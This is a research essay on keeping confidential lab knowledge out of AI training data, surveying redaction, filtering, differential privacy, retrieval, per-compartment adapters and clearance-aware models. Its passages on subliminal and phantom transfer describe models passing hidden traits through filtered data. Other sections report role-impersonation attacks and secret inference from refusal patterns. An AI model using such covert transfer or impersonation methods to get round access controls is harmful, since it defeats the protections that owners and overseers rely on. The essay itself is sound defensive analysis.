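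None of these experiments trained a current reasoning model on thousands of real transcripts from separate teams, so the size of the risk is uncertain. It is reasonable to expect a strong model that reasons in writing to make simple two-fact inferences like the one about March, if it recalls both facts. There is much less reason to expect it to reconstruct a whole research plan from faint hints in ten compartments.

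However, a single successful inference could have lasting effects. If the joint model writes in one of Dr. Chen's sessions that the next run will use ALPINE's recipe, that session becomes a transcript too. The lab's next model could then learn the conclusion from a document labeled SUMMIT, without having to infer it.

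## Keeping secrets out of the training data

A lab that doesn't want ALPINE's recipe in its successor model can try to keep it out when selecting training sessions from the pool. From mildest to strictest, it could redact named secrets, rewrite transcripts as general lessons, exclude whole compartments, or train on no internal transcripts at all. One example of the text these measures would apply to is the researcher's correction after run 212: "Leave the learning rate alone and switch to the second data mix earlier, as in run 187."

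| Measure | What the successor model trains on |
|---|---|
| Redaction | "Leave the learning rate alone and switch to [removed] earlier, as in [removed]." |
| Rewriting | "When a run becomes unstable, look at the data before changing other settings." |
| Excluding ALPINE | Nothing from this session, though SUMMIT's sessions stay in |
| No internal transcripts | Nothing from any team's sessions |

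The redaction tool did its job here, and the line still gives away most of the insight.

### Redacting named secrets

To redact transcripts, ALPINE's staff first list what the tool should look for, such as the codeword, file paths, the names of data mixes and the peak learning rate. The tool replaces each match with a marker, and the rest of the transcript goes into training. Redaction removes little of the skill shown in the transcripts, because the model can still learn how an agent plans a session or recovers from a crash. It mainly removes examples of choosing exact values.

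Automatic redaction works well for passwords and personal data. Software can find these without understanding the text, because an email address contains an @ sign and many access keys have a fixed format, and no agent needs them to learn how to do research. A secret learning rate of 0.00031 is harder to find because it looks like any other learning rate. An agent might also write it as 3.1e-4, or remark that it has doubled the old rate of 0.000155. A tool that removed every number would catch all of these, but a model trained on the transcripts would then learn very little about running experiments.

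Some secrets can't be redacted because no text states them. Suppose ALPINE's agents never use a popular method for stabilizing training because it interferes with the recipe. A model can learn that they avoid it from thousands of sessions in which the method never appears. The rule that connects data mixes to switching times is spread over forty sessions, each of which looks harmless. Someone would have to notice the rule before knowing to delete the switching times from all forty. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues chose not to match security controls to types of insight, partly because one insight often exists as code, documents and staff knowledge at the same time. That also makes it hard to list everything that needs redacting.

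A single redaction list for ten compartments would also be dangerous, because it would catalog the company's most valuable secrets and whoever ran the redaction tool would need it. The compartments could avoid this by each redacting their own sessions before they enter the common pool.

Incomplete redaction can increase what the model memorizes. Suppose the tool removes 0.00031 from the schedule file but misses 3.1e-4 in the command that the agent typed. The model can no longer learn to copy the number from the file, so training pushes it to produce the number from memory. In the bank experiment by Schwarzschild and colleagues, the model memorized customers' codes far better when it had to produce a code that the input omitted than when the input showed the code.

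Removing passages can work much better than removing whole documents when done well. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to keep medicine out of language models while leaving in related subjects such as biology. One filter dropped entire web pages about medicine, and another replaced only the medical words and phrases with a marker. In the largest models (1.8 billion parameters), replacing phrases reduced medical ability far more. These models predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power, compared with about one-thirtieth for the filter that dropped pages.

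Part of the reason is that pages about other subjects contain medical phrases. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up some French from short quotations in English documents. ALPINE's secrets are similarly scattered, a few lines at a time, through transcripts of up to 100,000 tokens.

Medicine is easier to filter out than ALPINE, though. It has its own vocabulary, yet the best classifier still disagreed with its reference labels on 11 percent of tokens. When the researchers deliberately added labeling errors, small increases made the filter much less effective. Medicine is also a huge subject, so a model that sees a few stray sentences still knows little about it, whereas the same amount of text could contain ALPINE's entire rule about code.

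### Rewriting transcripts as general lessons

Rewriting replaces a whole session with a short lesson. The closest parallel is the sanitized summary that an ALPINE researcher wrote for Dr. Chen, but that was a single summary for one reader. The lab would need a model to rewrite thousands of sessions, and that model would have to read all of them.

If the lab replaced transcripts with written advice, it would lose most of what made the transcripts attractive. A 300-step session shows a model what to do at each step, which a paragraph describing good practice can't do. The successor might be able to recite a lesson about unstable runs and still fail to apply it at step 200 of a session.

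A useful lesson may also be a secret. "Look at the data first" is safe to share because most engineers already know it. "Switch mixes earlier when there is a lot of code" would help the successor more because competitors don't know it. ALPINE's owner would probably approve many lessons like the first and very few like the second, and an automated rewriter would have to make the same distinction thousands of times.

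Text written by a model can also pass on something that its words don't express. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love owls, then have it continue lists of random-looking numbers. Software discards any answer that contains anything besides numbers. A "student" model, which starts from the same base model as the teacher, trains on the numbers alone. When the student is asked for its favorite animal, the answer is often "owl".

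The effect is strongest when teacher and student share a base model. A lab's rewriting model and successor model might well share one, and the rewriting model might also have trained on ALPINE's earlier sessions.

Researchers still disagree about when the effect occurs. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that it disappeared when they trained all of the student's weights instead of an adapter. It also depended heavily on the prompt. One student, trained on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, mentioned wolves in 50.4 percent of its answers when the opening instructions matched those used in training. Without those instructions the figure was 12.9 percent, not far above the 8.9 percent for a model not trained on the numbers. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also found no effect in three models when all the weights were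 trained.

Feng and colleagues repeated the comparison but tuned the training step size separately for each kind of student. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher that preferred cats, a fully trained student named cats 3 percent of the time, and a student with the smallest possible adapter named them 87 percent of the time. Full training could also pass on the preference, but it needed far more data. A lab with a very large set of model-written training examples therefore can't assume that full training will protect it.

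Research notes are very different from number lists and closer to the data in a variant called phantom transfer, where the teacher answers ordinary requests while secretly favoring, say, the United Kingdom. The student still picks up the preference after a filter that knows the target removes every answer that seems to hint at it. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) cites an earlier finding that paraphrasing the answers largely preserves the bias. Feng and colleagues report that people and models reading such answers can often spot faint traces of the preference, so the transfer may be partly a failure of filtering. The patterns in the number lists, by contrast, are "invisible to human inspection", according to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026).

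Auditors may get better tools for this. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) presents a method called SALVE, which works backward from a training set to an instruction that describes the hidden trait. It succeeded on preference data that researchers had selected to make a model flattering or misaligned.

These experiments measured preferences and broad traits, so they do not show that a specific fact can pass from one model to another through unrelated text. The student already knew about cats and only had to start favoring them, but it would have no reason to favor 0.00031 over hundreds of other learning rates. ALPINE's habit of switching data mixes early is more like a preference, so it seems more likely to pass this way, but that is a guess. A lab that rewrites its transcripts should worry first about what the lessons openly state.

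### Excluding whole compartments

To exclude ALPINE, the lab drops every session with ALPINE's label and trains on the others. Nobody has to judge which lines are sensitive, because the software checks a single field. The method depends on that field having survived the pipeline, and the lab gives up everything ALPINE's agents learned, including harmless skills such as restarting a crashed run. (It could still train a separate adapter on the excluded sessions for ALPINE's own staff.)

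The loss can spread to neighboring subjects. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Wikipedia without its biology articles. A stricter filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and environmental science, which contain some biology. This kept out more biology but disproportionately harmed the model's knowledge of those subjects. A lab would face the same choice when deciding whether to also remove transcripts from teams that work closely with ALPINE.

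ALPINE's secrets also appear outside ALPINE. The agent that schedules computing time has seen ALPINE's requests, Dr. Chen's sessions may quote the summary, and an earlier merged model may have stated one of ALPINE's findings in a session labeled SUMMIT. The lab needs a filter that reads the transcripts to catch these secrets.

Suppose the pool holds 200,000 transcripts and 10,000 of them carry ALPINE material. A filter that catches 98 percent sounds excellent, but it misses:

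10,000 × 0.02 = 200 transcripts

The 200 missed transcripts are only 0.1 percent of the pool, but they could still contain the recipe many times over, because sessions from one team repeat the same few facts. If a finding appears in 100 transcripts and the filter's mistakes are independent, the chance that it catches all of them is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13 percent. In practice the mistakes would cluster, because a filter that doesn't recognize "mix C" as a secret will miss it everywhere. To reduce the expected number of missed transcripts to one, the lab would need a filter that catches 99.99 percent of the sensitive transcripts.

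Labels make the problem smaller. If 9,500 of the 10,000 transcripts come from ALPINE's own accounts, the lab can drop those with certainty and use the filter only to find the other 500. If the filter caught 98 percent of those, it would miss ten. But the 500 would be the hardest cases, since they come from people and agents who use other teams' vocabulary, and a filter that caught only 80 percent would miss 100.

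### Evidence from dangerous biology

The best evidence that filtering can keep knowledge out of weights comes from biosecurity. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) wanted to train models that lacked knowledge relevant to biological weapons. For safety, they tested the models on less harmful knowledge from the same fields. They had a language model extract 6,178 technical terms from 15,231 papers that experts had marked as relevant. The simple version of their filter removed every document that contained at least two of the terms. The other version used a small classifier to decide which of those documents to remove.

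The team then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, on 550 billion tokens each. Filtering increased the total computation by less than 1 percent. The table gives the share of questions each model answered correctly. In the second test, the model judged each possible answer separately, so it couldn't eliminate weak options by comparing them. Guessing would score about 25 percent on either biology test.

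| Training data | Biology, multiple choice | Biology, answers judged separately | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Term list throughout | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Term list, with the classifier added in the final stage | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

On the second test, the filtered models did about as well as guessing, and their general ability hardly changed. The multiple-choice scores stayed above 25 percent, perhaps because models can learn tricks for that format.

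O'Brien and colleagues also tried to teach the filtered models the missing subject, with up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this far better than models whose knowledge the team had tried to suppress after training. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text did not raise the filtered models' biology scores at all. This helps a lab that updates its model every month, because unrelated training can make a model recall email addresses it had seemed to forget, but it can't bring back something the model never learned.

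Filtering the training data did not stop the models from using information in the prompt. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the abstract. If an ALPINE file reached Dr. Chen's session by mistake, a successor model trained without ALPINE could still explain it to her.

The team also trained models on altered versions of the papers, full of false information. This had no clear benefit over filtering and often raised the biology scores, possibly because the false papers still familiarized the model with the subject. A lab that replaced ALPINE's learning rate with a wrong one might likewise gain nothing over removing it, and its own researchers would get the wrong advice.

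The 98 percent figure also comes from *Deep Ignorance*, where the term list caught about that share of the relevant documents in two tests. But in the harder test, only 44 percent of the documents it flagged were relevant. The published scores imply that it flagged about 69 percent of the harmless documents in that test, many of which were ordinary biology papers. On general web text it removed only about 8 percent of documents, because most web pages have nothing to do with biology.

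A lab's pool resembles the harder test because SUMMIT's sessions are also full of data mixes and learning rates. If a filter flagged 69 percent of the 190,000 harmless transcripts, the lab would throw away about 131,000 of them and still miss 200 of ALPINE's. A better classifier would discard fewer harmless transcripts, but ALPINE's staff would have to label thousands of sessions to train it.

The damage that the missed transcripts would do is less clear. Shilov and colleagues trained small models on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to filter out the Spanish. The models' Spanish improved quickly when the filter missed even a small share of it. The researchers argue that larger models will need more accurate filters, citing research in which the number of bad examples needed to influence a model stayed roughly constant as models grew. Rathi and Radford found that filtering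 out medical text became more effective as models grew, at least up to 1.8 billion parameters, though they warn that much larger models might learn from the few samples that slip through. Both studies concern whole languages or subjects, but ALPINE's recipe would fit into 33 bytes, so it seems safer for a lab to plan on the more pessimistic view.

### Training on no internal transcripts

The strictest measure replaces the pool of transcripts with public text, licensed data and exercises written for training. If the lab holds to it, no compartment's label applies to the model because of its training data, and all 90 researchers can use it. But the training data would never show an ALPINE agent losing a run at step 9,400 and recovering it, or a senior researcher explaining why. The model would have to learn how to carry out long research projects from examples the lab could buy or invent.

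If the lab bans only transcripts, secrets can still get into the training data in other ways. The lab might still train on its internal code, which contains schedule_v7.py. It might build exercises from its own repositories, as MiniMax does with public ones, or use text written by an older model that trained on transcripts. The ban has to cover all of these, and the people who prepare training data have to know where each dataset came from.

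Even then, the successor could reveal something about ALPINE, because the lab would presumably use ALPINE's recipe to train it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that access to a model's weights can reveal some of the innovations behind it, and that outsiders can sometimes infer part of a model's design from its answers and speed. Such leaks reveal much less than a model that can recite the recipe.

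### Limiting what any one transcript can do

A lab could keep all its transcripts and limit how much the model learns from each. Differential privacy is the mathematical version of this idea. Imagine training the model twice, once with a particular transcript and once without it. Training involves some randomness, so each version has a range of possible outcomes. The guarantee is that, for any set of outcomes:

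probability with the transcript ≤ e^ε × probability without it

The same must hold with the two sides swapped. The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the guarantee, and smaller is stronger. To achieve it, training software usually caps how far any single example can move the weights at each step, then adds random noise to the combined change. (Most practical versions also allow a tiny probability that the guarantee fails.)

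If ε is 1, e^ε is about 2.7. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a certain transcript was in the training data. No matter how the rival questions the model, the answers can't justify raising that estimate above about 73 percent. That is useful protection for a patient whose record appears once in a dataset.

ALPINE's secret appears in more than one transcript. Suppose it appears in 500, and the guarantee for each transcript is ε = 1. To compare a model trained on all 500 with a model trained on none, we can remove the transcripts one at a time. Each removal can change the probability of an outcome by up to a factor of e, so 500 removals can change it by up to a factor of e⁵⁰⁰. The basic bound for the group is therefore ε = 500. Since e⁵⁰⁰ has 218 digits and no probability can exceed 1, this limit rules out practically nothing. The model won't necessarily leak the secret,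 but the guarantee no longer provides meaningful protection against a leak.

The lab also has to check what its software counts as one example. If the software splits a session into 300 samples and protects each sample at ε = 1, the basic bound for the whole session is ε = 300.

To get ε = 1 for the group of 500, the lab could set ε to 0.002 for each transcript, which would require far more noise. It could also treat each compartment as a single record, so that adding or removing the whole of ALPINE would barely change the model. That would protect ALPINE's secrets, but the model could learn very little specific to ALPINE, so including its transcripts would bring little benefit. This conflict is hard to avoid because differential privacy hides what is specific to one record while letting the model learn what many records have in common, and ALPINE's most valuable rule is something its records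 have in common.

### Fetching secrets when someone needs them

If the secrets stay out of the weights, researchers still need a way to use them with the model. Intelligence agencies have the same problem. *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026), an April article in Fortune, describes how several companies handle it for the US government. Emily Harding, a former CIA analyst, described the risk of training a model on secrets: "Feed it enough, it knows too much." If it gets too little, she added, it can't do its job.

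The companies address this with permission-checked retrieval. Sensitive documents stay in secure libraries, indexed by meaning as well as by keyword. In German's example, an analyst who works on Iraq asks for the number of US warships in the Persian Gulf. The system searches the library she has clearance for, finds recent intelligence reports and passes the relevant details to a commercial language model on secure servers, and the model uses them to write an answer. If she asks about Chinese military technology, the system finds nothing, because her library has no such documents and the model was never trained on any.

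Dr. Chen's version would search SUMMIT's library and any summaries that ALPINE's owner had released to her. A colleague in ALPINE could ask the same model the same question and get the recipe. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for dangerous biology, in which a company's filtered model can consult a restricted database only when working for a trusted user. This is possible because filtered models can still use what they read in the prompt, which O'Brien and colleagues found to be a weakness of filtering.

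If a model retrieves secrets instead of being trained on them, the lab keeps its permission checks and access logs. Using retrieval may not hurt performance on simple facts, since the models tested on 2024 news did much better with the relevant passages in the prompt than after training on them.

Retrieval can't replace training on the transcripts, though. A search returns documents that resemble the question. If nobody has written down the rule that connects forty sessions, a search can't find it, and a model that reads only a few of the sessions may not be able to work it out. A model trained on all forty might have learned it. The company founders and executives quoted in German's article also have an interest in selling these retrieval systems, and the article doesn't measure how often the systems return documents they shouldn't.

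Each use of retrieval creates a new transcript. When an ALPINE researcher asks about the recipe, the fetched text goes into the prompt and the session log records it. According to German, secure systems often delete questions and answers when a session ends, so that no later model can train on them. A research lab may want to keep its logs to investigate leaks and check on its agents. If so, it has to store them under the right labels and keep them out of the training pool.

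The retrieval software can identify which library each document came from, so it can add ALPINE's label to a transcript as soon as the session fetches anything from ALPINE's library. Nobody then has to find the secret later by reading. The label also has to follow the model's answer. If a researcher pastes that answer into a shared design document and another agent opens the document the next day, the second agent's transcript contains ALPINE material even though that agent never accessed ALPINE's library. RAND's file tags at ISL4 are meant to track copies like this. Without them, the lab would need its 98 percent filter again for every new batch of transcripts.

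## Separate adapters, and shared models that refuse by clearance

A lab that keeps ALPINE's sessions out of its successor model can still train a small adapter on them, attach it when ALPINE's staff use the model, and leave it off for everyone else. SUMMIT and the other eight compartments each get their own adapter. Alternatively, the lab can train one model on everything and teach it to withhold each compartment's secrets from people who aren't cleared for it. Dr. Chen might not notice the difference, since neither system is supposed to give her the recipe, but the shared model she uses would have the recipe in its weights.

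### What an adapter adds

A language model consists largely of weight matrices, which are tables of numbers. When a layer of the model receives a list of numbers x, it multiplies x by a matrix W and passes on the result, Wx. Ordinary fine-tuning changes W itself. LoRA leaves W fixed and learns a correction made from two thin matrices, B and A:

output = Wx + BAx

If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8, B is 4,096 by 8 and A is 8 by 4,096, so together they hold 65,536 numbers, or 0.4 percent as many as W. The rank limits what the correction can do, because A reduces x to eight numbers and B computes the whole change in the output from those eight. The correction still has plenty of room for ALPINE's recipe, which would fit into 33 bytes.

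Security depends on keeping the two terms separate. If the lab trains W without ALPINE's data and then trains only B and A on ALPINE's transcripts, everything the model learns from those transcripts is in B and A. With B and A removed, the output is Wx, as it was before ALPINE's training began. This protection doesn't depend on software detecting secrets or suspicious questions.

### Conditions for real separation

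Besides the base model and the ten adapters, the lab needs a loader. This is an ordinary program outside the model that checks who has logged in, looks up that person's clearances and attaches only the matching adapters. Alabdulkareem, Arnold and colleagues (2024), in *SecureLLM*, call this kind of design provably secure, because the weights that serve a user have trained only on data the user may see. The proof is short, and it depends on conditions that a lab could easily break:

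- The base model contains no compartment's secrets. Internal code, documents and text written by earlier models can all bring them in.
- Each adapter trains on one compartment's material only. If an ALPINE finding appears in a SUMMIT session, it goes into SUMMIT's adapter, and the loader correctly attaches that adapter for Dr. Chen. The lab therefore still needs a filter for stray secrets.
- The loader decides from the login and ignores anything in the prompt. Users can't download adapter files or attach them themselves.
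- No other trained component learns from several compartments and then serves everyone.

If all of these hold, Dr. Chen can question the model for a year without getting anything it learned from ALPINE's transcripts. She might still guess part of the recipe from public papers, or find it in a file someone shared by mistake.

### Researchers with more than one clearance

Dr. Chen is an easy case because she has only one clearance. In the ten-compartment lab described earlier, each of the 90 researchers has two clearances. If the lab trained a separate model for every combination of compartments, it would need 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 models. If it covered only the pairs its researchers hold, it would still need 45 models, each for two people, and ALPINE's transcripts would go into nine of them. Ten adapters would be enough if the loader could attach two at once and the resulting model used both well.

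Alabdulkareem and colleagues tested this with three small databases on unrelated subjects. For each database, they trained an adapter for Llama-2-7B, an open model, to turn English questions into database queries. Some questions needed tables from two or three databases. The table shows the number of changes needed to correct the model's queries, divided by the size of the correct query, so 0 is perfect.

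| Training and combination | Questions about one database | Questions across databases |
|---|---|---|
| One adapter, trained on all three databases and on questions across them | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| One adapter, trained on all three but never on questions across them | 0.0 | 0.4 to 1.0 |
| Three adapters, highest score for each token | 0.0 to 0.1 | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| Three adapters, outputs added in each layer | 0.7 to 1.0 | 0.7 to 1.0 |
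| Three adapters, matrices added | 1.2 to 2.7 | 1.6 to 2.2 |

The algebra suggests why adding the matrices worked so badly. If the loader adds ALPINE's matrices (B₁ and A₁) to SUMMIT's (B₂ and A₂) before multiplying, it gets:

(B₁ + B₂)(A₁ + A₂) = B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁

The last two terms pair one compartment's B with the other's A, which were never trained together. Running each adapter separately and adding the outputs removes those terms, and it performed better. The best method ran the whole model once per adapter and kept each possible next token's highest score across the runs. Answering someone with two clearances then takes twice as much computation.

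By edit distance, this method did about as well as the adapter trained on all three databases together, but that adapter got at most 1.7 percent of the cross-database questions right. Alabdulkareem and colleagues don't report how many queries the combined adapters got exactly right. The only version that answered cross-database questions reliably had been trained on such questions. Training that way would require our lab to write examples that combine ALPINE's secrets with SUMMIT's, which the compartments are meant to prevent.

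Taking the highest score also suits databases unusually well, because each table name belongs to only one database. A research conclusion may need information from both compartments at once. The adapters might still reach such a conclusion together, because both runs read the text written so far. ALPINE's adapter might write that the recipe needs worked engineering solutions, and SUMMIT's might then add that the solutions arrive in March. This is a guess, since the experiment involved no written reasoning.

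In *AdapterSwap*, Fleshman, Khan and colleagues (2024) got their best results by choosing one adapter for each question. They treated 21 websites as 21 access groups and trained an adapter on each. A retriever, which is a small statistical model, compared the question with samples from every site and ranked the adapters the user was permitted to use. The language model then had to complete a document from its first half. The scores below are perplexities, and lower is better. Perplexity is e raised to the average penalty per token, so a score of 2 is like choosing between two equally likely tokens at every step.

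| Base model | Top-ranked adapter | Average of the top two | Right adapter off limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 4.2 | 14.4 | 16.1 |
| Gemma-7B | 3.1 | 588 | 68.0 |
| Llama-2-7B | 2.4 | 19.5 | 15.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.9 | 34.8 | 28.2 |

The last column shows that the access control worked, because the models did far worse without the right adapter. The middle column is discouraging for anyone with two clearances, because in three of the four models, averaging two adapters was worse than having no access to the right one. However, the test favors single adapters, since each document came from a single website. Fleshman and colleagues also cite earlier work in which mixtures helped with unfamiliar subjects.

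The retriever picked the right adapter 69 to 81 percent of the time. It breaks the last of our four conditions, because it learned from samples of every group's documents and serves everyone. A lab could do without it by asking researchers to choose a compartment when they start a session, since most of them presumably know which project they're working on.

Two systems from 2025, AC-LoRA and Permissioned LLMs, also train one adapter per domain of data. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *PERMIT* that such fixed divisions scale poorly as roles and permission levels multiply. That is a serious problem for a hospital where the receptionist, the accountant and the surgeon are each allowed to see different lines of the same record. It matters less in a lab with ten compartments, where adding an eleventh project requires training one more adapter.

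### The cost of learning separately

Even if the loader works perfectly, SUMMIT's adapter can't benefit from ALPINE's experience, so the lab loses much of what it hoped to gain from training on transcripts.

Segal, Shabtai and Elovici (2025) measured a loss of this kind in *DOMBA*. They treated ten kinds of dish in a set of recipes as ten access levels, and 50 films in a set of reviews as 50 access levels. They compared a separate model for each level, one model trained on everything, and their own system, also called DOMBA. The table gives perplexity on new documents from the same levels.

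| Training | Recipes | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| A separate model for each level | 27.9 | 54.2 |
| DOMBA | 16.9 | 42.5 |
| One model trained on everything | 15.6 | 41.6 |

Separation hurt performance a lot in this experiment, but it would probably hurt less at an AI lab. The base model had only 117 million parameters and had trained on books, so each separate model had to learn what a recipe looks like from about 400 to 2,300 examples. A modern base model can write code and plan an experiment before it sees any of ALPINE's sessions.

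DOMBA recovers most of the loss by running two models and suppressing whatever only one of them has learned. The lab would set it up like this:

1. Divide the compartments into two groups and train one submodel on each group's data.
2. For each compartment, take the submodel that hasn't seen its data and fine-tune a copy of it on that data.
3. When someone from the compartment asks a question, run both submodels and give each possible next token the lower of its two scores.

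Suppose ALPINE is in the first group and SUMMIT is in the second. For Dr. Chen, the lab fine-tunes the first submodel on SUMMIT's data, so both submodels have learned from SUMMIT but only the first has learned from ALPINE. A token's score is its probability divided by the geometric mean of all the token probabilities at that point in the text. If ALPINE's secret value, 0.00031, scores 1,000 in the first submodel and 2 in the second, the method uses the lower score, 2. An ordinary average would be 501, which would reveal most of the secret. SUMMIT's facts remain available because they score highly in both submodels.

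Segal and colleagues prove that no other way of combining the two models could guarantee a better worst-case limit on exposure. They also planted canaries, each made of seven random words and repeated 30 times in one level's data. When one model trained on everything, the canaries' median exposure was 14.5 bits for recipes and 28.0 for films. DOMBA reduced it to 2.9 and 2.4. An exposure of about 1 would mean that the model had memorized nothing. In another test, an attacker tried to tell an access level's real secret phrases from decoys. The attack scored 0.54 for recipes and 0.62 for films against DOMBA, compared with 0.5 for random guessing, so some traces of the secrets remained.

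The method fails if a secret is in both groups, so compartments that share a secret must go into the same group. If ALPINE shares a secret with SUMMIT, SUMMIT shares one with a third compartment, and so on through all ten, then all ten belong in one group and there is no second submodel to balance it. Research compartments in one company could easily be linked like this. The submodels' weights also hold several compartments' secrets, so a thief who copied the first submodel could run it alone, without the balancing. Segal and colleagues didn't test users with several clearances.

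*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes GRAM, a method for sharing learning inside one model. GRAM builds on gradient routing, a 2024 technique in which the label on a training example determines which weights the example may change. Selective gradient masking, a 2025 successor to gradient routing, comes from the paper in which Shilov and colleagues tried to filter Spanish out of children's stories. This technique confines updates from labeled examples to a reserved set of weights, which the developer can switch off after training.

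GRAM adds a small module for each restricted subject next to the main block of weights in each layer. When the model trains on a batch of virology papers, the text passes through both the shared weights and the virology module. Training always updates the module but updates the shared weights only some of the time. For users without access to virology, the lab switches that module off.

The main experiment trained models with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of general text, plus about 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for a company's private code. With a module switched off, the model performed much like one that had never trained on that subject. GRAM produced all five versions, one with no modules and one for each subject, using a fifth of the compute needed to train five separate models. In smaller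 tests on children's stories, the separation still worked with as many as 20 modules.

LoRA adapters did about as well as GRAM when Roland and colleagues attached one at a time. When they attached all four and added the results, performance generally fell, while GRAM's modules worked just as well together as alone. GRAM's result is the best so far for a researcher with two clearances, who would need two modules at once. Roland and colleagues can't yet explain the difference. One possible reason is that a LoRA adapter is trained with no other adapter attached, so it receives unfamiliar inputs once another adapter has changed the layers below it.

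GRAM also coped better with missing labels, which could help a lab that has lost some of its compartment names. When half the training data had no labels, the researchers compared each method's performance on switched-off subjects with that of an ordinary model trained on everything. With GRAM, performance matched what the ordinary model had reached after 60 percent of its training. With data filtering and LoRA, it matched what the ordinary model had reached after 85 percent, because both methods had to treat unlabeled virology papers as general text. GRAM probably coped better because once a module has specialized in virology, unlabeled virology papers mostly change that module.

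However, GRAM doesn't meet our first condition. In the main experiment, the restricted data had a 50 percent chance of updating the shared weights as well as the module. If a lab used the same setting, about half of the updates from ALPINE's transcripts would also change the weights everyone uses, so by the union-of-labels rule everyone would need clearance for ALPINE. The experiments measured average performance over whole subjects, and a 33-byte recipe could be in the shared weights without noticeably changing that average. A lab could set the chance to zero, but the model would then learn less about each restricted subject.

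Roland and colleagues suggest that GRAM does well partly because what the model learns in one domain helps it in the others. In ALPINE's case, the updates that carried such lessons to other teams could also carry the learning rate. GRAM is also a method for a model's main training. Nobody knows whether the separation would last through the later stages, when a lab would be most likely to use its transcripts.

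Other designs give up more of the shared learning. FlexOlmo, from the Allen Institute for AI, trains expert modules separately on different owners' data, then joins them. DEMix, an older design, has one module per domain and no shared core, so each module has to learn basic language from its own data. DEMix did poorly when some domains had much less data than others.

The lab could share more cautiously by training the base model only on harmless sessions. ALPINE's owner could approve transcripts about crashed servers and broken software, and hold back anything related to the recipe. The base model would then learn how to work through long, frustrating experiments without learning their results. Most of the lab's sessions may not need a compartment, in which case it would need adapters only for a few projects with valuable secrets.

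SUMMIT would still never learn ALPINE's rule for switching data mixes early. No training method can change that, because the compartment exists to keep the rule from SUMMIT. If the lab wants everyone to use the rule, it has to open the compartment.

### One model that checks clearances itself

A lab that wants to keep all the shared learning could train one model on all ten compartments and teach it to answer according to each user's clearance. SudoLM (2025) is an early attempt to teach a model to control access to knowledge in its weights.

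Almheiri, Kongrat and colleagues (2025), in *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations*, trained models for imaginary companies with 20 roles. Each request began with the person's position, and the model had to answer or refuse. On requests adapted from a public dataset, six open models wrongly granted 24 to 34 percent of the forbidden requests and wrongly refused 17 to 23 percent of the permitted ones. Separate classifiers that only decided whether to allow a request did better, but the best still allowed 18 percent of the forbidden ones. The test was hard because the researchers had assigned permissions by automatically grouping similar requests. The boundaries between real compartments might be clearer. Still, wrongly granting a quarter of forbidden requests would be unacceptable in a file server.

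Other researchers adjust the model while it runs. Each layer of a model produces a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each piece of text it processes. In *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that the same question produces noticeably different hidden states under different permissions. They average the states from sample questions to get a reference point for each permission. When a new question arrives, software measures how far its hidden state is from the reference point for the user's permission. If the distance is small, the model answers normally, and if it is very large, the model refuses. In between, the software pushes the hidden state toward that reference point and away from the others.

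The tests covered three open models and questions from five company departments. Attackers who pretended to have another role succeeded 8 to 10 percent of the time, compared with about 90 percent when the models had no access rules and around 30 percent when the rules were written in the prompt. That is a large improvement, but an attacker can try more than once. If one attack in ten works and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent.

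PERMIT similarly uses a small learned adjustment for each permission level. In tests on hospital records, models without rules revealed restricted information in about 97 percent of cases. PERMIT's best version reduced this to zero for Llama 3.1 8B and 2.5 percent for Qwen2.5-7B, while written rules in the prompt reduced it to 9 and 42 percent, respectively. Under attack, the Llama model with PERMIT leaked 1 percent of the time. Sun and colleagues offer no formal guarantee, and they recommend PERMIT as an addition to existing access controls.

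In the PERMIT tests, the restricted record was in the prompt. Neither experiment trained secrets into the weights and then tried to extract them. The results are therefore more useful for cases where an ALPINE file reaches one of Dr. Chen's sessions by mistake. The adapter loader can't help there, because the model can read the file without ALPINE's adapter. A lab could reasonably use both kinds of protection.

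Teaching a shared model to refuse changes its behavior but does not, on its own, remove the secrets. Dr. Chen and an ALPINE researcher would use the same weights. Dr. Chen's clearance might change a line at the top of the prompt or shift some hidden states, but the recipe would still be in the model. Someone who stole the weights could run them without the access rules or fine-tune them to weaken the refusals. The company's own updates might also make the protection less reliable, since later training can bring back memorized details without changing how often the model refuses, as it did with the Enron email addresses.

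Refusals also depend on the model recognizing what a question is about. If Dr. Chen asks for ALPINE's peak learning rate, a well-trained model may refuse. But if she asks it to write a configuration file for a small test of her data, it might fill in 0.00031 because it learned that value from ALPINE's runs, even though neither of them mentioned ALPINE.

A refusal can also reveal information. Suppose an intruder asks whether training becomes unstable when code makes up more than a quarter of the data, then a third, then half. If the model answers "no" to some questions and refuses others, the intruder could use the pattern to help infer the secret. A model never trained on ALPINE's transcripts could only guess, and its guesses would contain no new information.

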